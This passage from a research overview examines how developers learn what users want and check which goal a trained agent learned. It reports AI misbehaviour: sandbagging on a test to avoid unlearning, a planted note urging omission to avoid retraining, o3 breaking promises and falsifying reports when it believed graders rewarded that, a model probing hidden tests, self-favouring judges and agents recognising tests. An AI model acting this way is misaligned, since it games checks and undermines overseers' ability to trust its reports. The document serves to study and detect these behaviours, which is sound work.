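More recent results also favour training. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and 83.95 per cent of its decisions about whether to ask were correct.

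The best evidence on getting answers from people comes from M R and colleagues. They removed up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. Training raised that share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent when the simulated user answered every question. Training made no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better.

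In the study with people, participants looked at a photograph, described it to the assistant and answered questions until they chose to stop. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The final image moved about twice as far towards the photograph, although the improvement was small in both cases. The trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers, so participants read and wrote more words overall. Similarly, one careful question about a whole folder may be better for a user of the shared drive than five quick ones about single files.

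### When the user has no answer yet

In all these training methods and benchmarks, the right answer exists before anyone asks. Pu and colleagues' simulated user can read the original instructions, and M R and colleagues' participants could look at the photograph throughout. The answer is even more fixed in QuestBench, which, as Pu and colleagues describe it, uses reasoning problems that each lack exactly one piece of information. UserBench is closer to a real conversation because its simulated users start with incomplete goals and reveal their preferences gradually, but those preferences may already be fully formed when the conversation starts.

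Reward identification often involves wishes that the user has not formed or can't express. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a drive may never have thought about whether spare copies of contracts matter. If the agent asks, they may agree to delete the copies because it seems tidy, then regret it during an audit. Asking again straight away would produce the same answer, because they understood the question and answered honestly. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate work may have uncertain or changing preferences, and may want the assistant to make some of the decisions.

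The rule for asking treats the intent θ as fixed and the answer as evidence of it, perhaps with some errors. It doesn't account for cases where the question leads the user to form a preference. In those cases, the answer can depend on the wording. For example, a user may reply differently to "Shall I remove the clutter?" and "Shall I delete the spare contracts?" even when both refer to the same files.

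Other forms of evidence can help here, despite their drawbacks. A user who can't define "tidy" may still recognise a tidy drive when choosing between two. An agent could also move the files it would have deleted into a holding folder for a month and count every file the user retrieves as a correction. The user would find out which files they needed when they went looking for them. The folder would take up storage, and this method would still fail for files needed less than once a month, such as papers for a yearly audit.

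## What goes wrong when language models stand in for the human

Answering an agent's questions takes a user's time, so developers often have a language model answer instead. The same model may also have proposed the candidate intents, written the scenarios and predicted what each user would do, and it may grade the result. The model can then make the same mistake at every step, in which case comparing the steps won't reveal it.

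Suppose a model treats spare copies as clutter. When it lists candidate intents for cleaning up the shared drive, it includes the usual four but omits that of a user preparing for an audit. When it plays the user, it agrees to delete the copies of signed contracts. When it grades the result, it gives the tidied drive a perfect score. None of these steps reveals a problem, and the real user loses the copies.

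In the earlier example, four answers from the user raised the probability of "remove only duplicates" from 25 to 97.6 per cent. If the model makes up the same four answers and treats them as the user's, Bayes' rule still gives 97.6 per cent. But the made-up answers depend on the user only through the request and the files, which the model already had, so they add no information about what this user wants, however many the model writes.

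### When a simulated user does no harm

A *user simulator* is a language model prompted to answer as a user would. It can save labour safely if people still supply the deciding evidence. The simulator that M R and colleagues used for training passed on facts from a full description of each picture. If training with it had led the assistant to ask useless questions, their 456 sessions with real people would have shown this.

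*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a smaller check, using an agent that has to find a particular object. It reports that 47 of 50 simulated answers were accurate and sufficient, two were incomplete and one was wrong. On 50 tasks, the agent succeeded 27 times with a real person and 29 times with the simulated user, although the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated ones 30.2. A test of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

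In both cases, the simulated user had access to the right answer. A model told to play "a typical user" of a shared drive has no such answer and can only predict what that user would want. The simulated users of Ma and colleagues are an intermediate case, because human raters checked some of the scoring but no real users supplied the goals.

### Five users who make the same mistake

Suppose five simulated users vote on whether to delete a folder, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

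0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94.

If the five voters always make the same errors, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter. The table also includes an intermediate case in which all five give the same answer on half of the questions and vote independently on the rest.

| How the five users err | Majority is right | Unanimous vote is right | Equivalent independent users |
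|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 99.9% | 5 |
| Together on half of the questions | 87% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Always together | 80% | 80% | 1 |

The last column comes from a standard formula in survey statistics. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Here ρ is 0, 0.5 and 1. Unanimity suffers most from shared errors, as it did when a faulty simulator mixed up the same two files on every run.

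A panel of language models can be barely more accurate than its best member because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings, but a panel meant to stand in for people still has to predict what most of them would say.

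### Errors shared across companies

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

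*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the table covers the 400 pairs that every panel judged.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
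| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row were all wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of this, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Even so, three matching verdicts from these models give a developer little more evidence than one.

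### How simulated users differ from real ones

Shared errors would matter less if simulated users behaved like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. They scored resemblance to people from 0 to 100, combining conversational habits, ratings of the agent and task outcomes. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

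The differences made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Most of these simulators are now old, but *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still revealed much more of the task in their first message than real users, who revealed 56 per cent. An agent tested on such simulators gets little practice at finding out what a user has left unsaid.

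A simulator may also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Across tasks of varying difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

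For reward identification, the most important question is how users react when the agent gets their wishes wrong. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had a model write the user's next message in 1,777 real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Another model then labelled whether each real or simulated message pushed back against the assistant.

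| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users (GPT-6 Luna) who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, and was judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user, and was judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas the simulator objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulated one refuted it. When playing a user with an odd reason for keeping a folder, a simulator like this might correct the reason instead of insisting on it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, however, responded to disagreement about as strongly as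 real users did, although they pushed back far more often overall.

Some simulators can't express certain wishes. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user has an assigned goal and no way to give it up. The paper compared simulated customers with real purchase records and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who didn't buy. The equivalent on a shared drive is a user who looks at the agent's plan and decides to leave everything where it is.

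A high success rate doesn't show that the simulated user behaved properly. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user broke its rules in nearly a quarter of successful runs. Developers can train better simulators, and *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a purpose-built simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. The comparison tested the agents with nine users not used in training, but all nine were language models and could share the simulator's errors.

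### Models that grade their own work

The last step, grading, has a similar problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether pieces of code passed particular tests, and a program could verify the answers. Most judges wrongly passed their own failures at a higher rate than failures by unrelated models. For GPT-5 the rate was about 20 times higher, even though 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. A model that misreads a requirement while writing code may well misread it again while checking the code.

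The preference can extend to other models trained on the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small student models on 30,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. They compared judges in pairs and scored how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a judge gives its own student 60 per cent of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40 per cent, the average is 50 and the excess is 20 per cent. The mean excess was 24 to 28 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the student, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero result may mean neither judge was biased, but two judges with the same bias would also score zero.

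A language-model judge can favour a model it has no direct link to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that all nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own.

Other results suggest that self-preference depends on the information the judge is given. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels showing who had made them, and returned when they were labeled, even falsely. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own model family in its data. However, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used medical answers written as ordinary text and found that every judge ranked its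 own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference.

A developer could have the judge compare lists of the files left on the drive instead of reading the agent's own report. This would remove most of the style from what the judge sees, but a judge that classifies copies of contracts as clutter would still approve of deleting them.

### Traits that pass through generated data

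An agent trained on conversations written by a model may pick up traits that the conversations don't appear to contain. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the sequences and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. When the numbers came instead from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, about 10 per cent of the copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, and some called for violence.

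Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. It occurred only when the two models had the same or closely matched base models. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways, so training one to imitate the other on any text moves its weights towards the other's. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt had no effect, so the risk applies to training an agent on generated data, not to showing it a generated scenario.

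Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, could produce the effect in open models only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. A replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the effect but found essentially none of it in one model family.

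*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that paraphrases of ordinary sentences raised a model's preference for an animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a tendency to hack in agent tasks could also transfer. The effect is too erratic to assume in any given case, but a developer wouldn't detect it by reading the data. Developers can avoid most of the risk by generating the data with a model that has a different base from the agent's.

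### What each safeguard catches

Using models from different families to propose intents, play the user and grade the results catches the quirks of a single model, including much of its preference for its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Mixing families also doesn't catch errors that most models share, such as those on the 51 items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong. Disagreement between models is still a useful reason to consult a person, although it sometimes reflects only vague instructions, as in the earlier study of model specifications.

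**Human answers on a held-out sample** can catch errors that every model shares, as long as those errors turn up in the sample and people recognise them. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases, then checking whether the conclusions from simulation still hold. Model judgements can't replace much of this work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

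Pu and colleagues used agents' actual results, not a model's prediction, to judge whether missing information mattered. Checking outcomes with a program catches wrong beliefs about what an action does, but it can't show whether the user wanted that outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' study, τ-bench's automatic check failed many conversations because the final database didn't match the expected one, yet the people playing the customer considered 70.6 per cent of those conversations successful. They also considered a third of the conversations that passed to be failures or only partly successful.

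**Letting people edit the candidate intents** is the only one of these safeguards that can directly supply an intent no model has thought of. For example, a user who reads "remove only duplicates" may add "but keep the auditors' folder". The safeguard fails if the user hasn't thought of the audit either, or approves a list of sensible-looking intents without considering them carefully.

Developers can use a weaker model to check a stronger one, trusting it because it is too weak to deceive them deliberately. It may also make different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the error correlation between a frontier judge and a small one averaged 0.07, compared with about 0.4 between two frontier judges. But the small judges were wrong more often. With them added to the six frontier models, the majority vote was 91.5 per cent accurate, slightly below the 93.3 per cent of the best three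 alone. On a set of safety judgements, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. A weak model is therefore more useful for choosing which cases a person should review than for overruling a strong one.

### How many scenarios people need to check

A developer can measure how often simulated answers are wrong by having people answer some of the same scenarios. The developer should choose these at random from the situations the agent will meet, and people should answer before they see what the model said. If the model is wrong in a fraction p of scenarios, the chance that n independent checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence:

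p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The table shows this limit, along with the limits when the check finds one or three errors.

| Scenarios checked | None wrong | One wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If each check takes 15 minutes, as it did for the reviewers of recorded computer tasks in the previous section, 300 checks take 75 hours. That is too long to spend on one user's drive but reasonable for a product with many users. If the developer uses the results to improve the simulator, the next audit needs new scenarios.

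The checks also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 scenarios come from ten users, 30 from each, and the model's errors on the same user's scenarios have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated votes, the 300 checks are worth about 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent ones. Finding no errors then puts the upper limit on the error rate at roughly 4 per cent instead of 1.

People make mistakes too. If one human answer in ten is wrong, about 30 of the 300 will differ from even a perfect simulator's, so someone has to check each disagreement with the user. If the person and the model make the same mistake, the audit counts it as a success.

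A model can have a low error rate and still make very harmful errors that an audit misses. Suppose one folder in 1,000 holds the only copy of something that would take 40 hours to replace, and the model wrongly deletes every such folder. A random sample of 300 folders has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.999^300). The developer would need to check about 3,000 folders to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one. Averaged over every folder on the drive, these deletions waste 2.4 minutes per folder. If the model also mishandled 1 per cent of ordinary folders, at six minutes each, that would add less than four seconds per folder.

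Sampling dangerous folders separately is more efficient. A program can find every folder that contains a file with no backup, and people can check 150 of those and 150 others. If they find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2 per cent for each group. But the program would put the auditors' folder in the ordinary group, because every contract in it has an original somewhere else. Someone at the company would have to point out that the folder matters.

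## How to check which goal the trained agent learned

Suppose the developers correctly conclude that users of the shared drive want only exact duplicates removed. The agent they train may still learn to delete any file with "copy" in its name if that earns the same reward on the training drives.

Discriminating scenarios can help here too, but the candidate goals now describe the agent instead of the user. The table shows what three possible agents would do on a test drive. A *grader* is the program or model that scores an agent's work. The one in this example correctly rewards removing exact duplicates.

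| File on the test drive | Agent removes exact duplicates | Agent removes files with "copy" in the name | Agent does whatever the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sales copy", an exact duplicate | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| "Advertising copy", the only version | Keep | Delete | Keep |
| "Budget", an exact duplicate | Delete | Keep | Delete |

The second and third files reveal an agent that identifies duplicates by their file names. But no file on the drive distinguishes an agent that wants duplicates removed from one that wants a high score.

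An agent is in some ways easier to test than a person, because developers can reset the drive and run the agent a thousand times without tiring it. But an agent that leaves "Budget" in place may have failed to find the duplicate, so developers should first check that it can find such files when the instructions tell it exactly what to look for.

### Asking the agent what it values

Developers could also ask the agent about its goal, but its answers may not match its choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared answers with choices in 24 language models, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, which gave its *stated* preferences. They also had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas and worked out which values its choices favoured, which gave its *revealed* preferences. They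 then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The correlation between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas depended heavily on which answers the model could give. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also call two abstract values equal or answer "it depends", because weak preferences then dropped out of the stated ranking. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few choices remained to rank.

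An agent's firm statements may therefore be useful evidence, while a forced answer may reflect little more than the question's format. Reminding a model of its own stated ranking did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and the match got worse for the Claude models. The dilemmas were also only written questions. Dong and colleagues found that a model's priorities between conflicting values can change when it has to carry out a task, so developers need to watch the agent work.

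### When a short test is enough

A finite set of scenarios can confirm that an agent learned the intended goal only under strict conditions. Suppose the agent always takes the best action for one of N listed goals, and for each wrong goal the developers have a scenario where the best action differs from the best action for the intended goal. They can then confirm the intended goal with at most N − 1 scenarios. Without a list or some other restriction on the possible goals, no finite test is enough, because another goal could lead to the same actions in every tested scenario and a different action in an untested one.

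Developers can use a known set of features instead of the list. Suppose the agent weighs free space against colleagues' time, and the developers want it to treat a gigabyte as worth ten minutes. They give it two folders of one gigabyte each. Colleagues would lose nine minutes if the agent deleted the first and eleven if it deleted the second. If the agent deletes only the first, it values a gigabyte at between nine and eleven minutes. Ten features have nine such exchange rates, so developers could check them all to similar precision with 18 scenarios, two for each rate.

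Both calculations assume that the agent pursues a single goal without mistakes and acts in the test as it would in use. A developer can repeat runs to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Finding out whether the agent would act differently outside the test is much harder.

### Training on the levels where the agent fails worst

Finding a wrong goal is more useful if training can then change it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way of doing this in simple games. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over random levels, which is why it can overlook a substitute goal that rarely fails. They instead minimise the worst failure. If G(π, θ) is the regret of policy π in level θ, training looks for the policy that solves

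min over π of [ max over θ of G(π, θ) ].

Kleine Buening and colleagues average regret over the different goals the user might have. Here the developers already know the reward function, so regret measures only how badly the agent performs.

Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and an agent with the substitute goal gets a reward of 0 there instead of 1. Its average loss is 0.001, but its largest regret is 1. An *adversary*, a program that picks levels to maximize regret, would keep choosing such levels until the agent stopped failing on them.

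Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training is good enough. A perfect policy has no regret in any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training comes within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. Nobody needs to know the substitute goal in advance. However, the guarantee covers only the levels available to the adversary, and the reward must be correct in each of them.

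The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. The last column shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary random training needed before the mouse learned the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
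| Keys and chests | Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made these levels as rare as 1 in 100,000 and compared two adversaries. Robust prioritised level replay stores and reuses the levels with the highest regret. It depends on drawing a distinguishing level by chance, and at that rate a million draws would include about ten. The other adversary, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones.

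In the corner game, every version of the regret method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while random training needed 10 per cent. The best version of ACCEL worked in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. In most of the tests, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they could, ACCEL could teach the intended goal even if the original supply contained no distinguishing levels.

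That best version used a separate algorithm to solve each maze and find the highest possible reward, which developers often couldn't do. A more practical version used the highest reward the agent had earned in that level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well on distinguishing levels by luck, so this estimate was too low and the regret looked small. The agent then learned the intended goal less well with ACCEL than with random training.

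For the shared drive, a program can compare file contents to work out exactly which duplicates a perfect agent would delete. An adversary could then rename files until the agent stopped relying on names. But no program can calculate the tidiest possible drive for an audit, so the adversary would have to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts, as in the version that failed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI does, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare failures. They tested it on small networks in mazes, not on language models. Training on matched scenarios greatly reduced harmful actions by the email agent described earlier, but that test measured only what the agent did, not why.

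### One action with several possible motives

A language-model agent that does something alarming may have a bad goal, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. In 2026, one research group built and revised more than 20 environments to practise telling such explanations apart. They arrived at five principles for designing them:

1. The behaviour should have several plausible explanations, or none that comes to mind straight away.
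2. It should not follow from a well-known result of training, such as a tendency to be honest.
3. The user's instructions should have one clear meaning.
4. Nothing in the environment should suggest the behaviour or supply a reason for it.
5. The situation should be realistic, and the model should not suspect a test.

The first two principles are for choosing cases worth investigating. The other three also apply to ordinary tests of an agent's goal, because they rule out explanations unrelated to the goal. In one of the group's environments, a model had to report on every file in a folder. One file was a note, apparently from an earlier copy of the model, advising it to leave the note out of the report to avoid retraining. A model that left it out might have wanted to protect itself, or it might just have followed the advice.

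A test of the agent's goal should start from a clear request. Otherwise, when the agent does the wrong thing, developers can't tell whether it has the wrong goal or misread the request. Scenarios for learning what a user wants can start from an unclear request, since the user's response is meant to clarify it.

The group's main example is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. The group told DeepSeek R1 in a prompt that it was taking an arithmetic test to decide whether it could be deployed. According to a documentation file, a model that scored above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would undergo *unlearning*, training that removes abilities. R1 could score close to 100 per cent, but scored 50 or less in about 60 per cent of runs.

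R1's written reasoning suggested that it often scored low because it thought the user wanted it to, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. It kept quoting a line about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, and only a low score led to deployment. The group removed that line and rewrote the documentation in two different ways. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5 per cent with one version and 4.2 per cent with the other, close to the rate when it had a reason to do well. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

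The group concludes that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the behaviour. Confusion is the most likely explanation, but the new versions did more than clarify the request. One added a comment above the consequences with an instruction for models to ignore them, and the other moved the consequences to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. Either change could have made the models pay less attention to the threat. A cleaner test would leave the threat where it was and change only what the user asks for.

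### Changing what the agent believes about its grader

An agent that wants a high score is harder to detect than one that misreads a request. It does what the user wants whenever the grader rewards that, so changing the files on the drive may never reveal that it is pursuing the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change the agent's beliefs instead. They define *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

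Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents that present a false claim as true, then train the model under test on those documents. They do this instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

They do this with two copies of the model. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI leaders who prefer double ones. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

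rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes when the leaders prefer them.

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing one. The opposing preference is essential because, in early experiments without it, models that learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted the same. A change in behaviour therefore did not show whose preference the model was following.

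Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

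They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

One test concerned honesty. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

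| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Anyone who tested the late version only under the second belief would have found it fairly trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a test where the agent could falsify reports to regulators.

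The safety organisation Redwood Research had separately trained two models to *reward-hack*, meaning to get high scores by cheating. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but developers have to measure reward-seeking in each model instead of assuming it. The o3 versions are also old. More recently, the evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden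 tests.

Measuring reward-seeking takes a lot of work. Testing three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions required training 36 separate copies of each version of o3, or 144 in all. A company that rents an agent to clean its drive could not do this, because it cannot retrain the model. Testing that agent would also require new documents, perhaps saying that the grader counts the gigabytes freed while users want their contracts kept.

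### Why more environments may not help

More environments can narrow down what a user wants, but they may not give the agent the right goal. They do discourage narrow shortcuts, as the mouse games show. However, a reward-seeker has no regret in any level where the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so an adversary that searches for high-regret levels finds none that would correct it. Højmark and colleagues argue for this reason that a wider range of training situations may not remove reward-seeking. Penalising bad behaviour may not remove it either, because the agent may learn only what the grader penalises.

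*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model of training, that varied training could even make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, so that researchers can test such arguments.

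Training can spread a trait without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, this is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where z measures how strongly a response shows the trait, w is how much training multiplies that response's probability, and Cov is their covariance. In a small simulation, training rewarded only the quality of actions, yet a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common. A trait that accompanied low quality became rarer. If no response showed a trait at all, training could not change how common it was.

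A calculation shows why variety in the training environments matters. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each one multiplies the weight of every rewarded strategy by 1.01. A shortcut works in only one kind of environment, so its weight grows only in updates from that kind. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so its weight grows in all 1,000 updates, but it starts with a ten-thousandth of the weight of any shortcut.

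| Kinds of environment | Updates that strengthen each shortcut | Updates that strengthen reward-seeking | Final weight of reward-seeking compared with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

With 100 kinds of environment, reward-seeking overtakes each shortcut despite its poor start. Similarly, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, no matter how unlikely it is at first. These models assume that a general strategy learned in one environment carries over to the others, which may be only partly true of a real agent.

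Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. If the grader is always right, this strategy gains from the same 1,000 updates as reward-seeking, so variety favours both equally over shortcuts. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only when the grader makes mistakes. If 10 per cent of the updates reward something the user would not want, reward-seeking gains from 100 updates that serving the user does not, and its weight relative to serving the user grows 2.7-fold. If only 1 per cent do, it grows by about a tenth. A developer who adds unusual drives to the training set should therefore check that the grader scores them correctly, because it is most likely to be wrong on those drives.

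Testing for reward-seeking alone might also miss related goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that training would favour about equally, though it says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, an agent might please its grader only to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues' measure would count this as reward-seeking as long as a grader was present, but would not show what the agent would do once nobody could modify it.

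### Agents that suspect a test

All these tests are less informative if the agent recognises them. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model had to choose between a grader's preference and someone else's. One model chose the user's preference because it expected the graders to reward that choice. Another called the grader's preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders. Both models would have appeared loyal to the user or developer, but for the wrong reason. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such reasoning is.

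Suppose an agent passes 300 random tests without a mistake. By the earlier calculation, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent. But if it recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, only about 30 of the runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit on its error rate in such cases rises to about 10 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 tests of the same kind, or 300 that the agent can't recognise.

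Developers can look for signs of suspicion in the agent's written reasoning, but they will miss some. In tests of reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs and took actions aimed at one in 39 to 42 per cent. Anthropic looked inside Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled runs, even where neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which is more direct evidence that the representation was influencing its behaviour.

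For an agent that cleans shared drives, a real user request may be the hardest test to recognise. The developer could let the agent work on the user's drive but hold back its deletions until someone has reviewed them. This makes the test safer for the user's files, but an agent that knows about the review may treat the reviewer as another grader.

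## Whether what models learn in pretraining makes identification unnecessary

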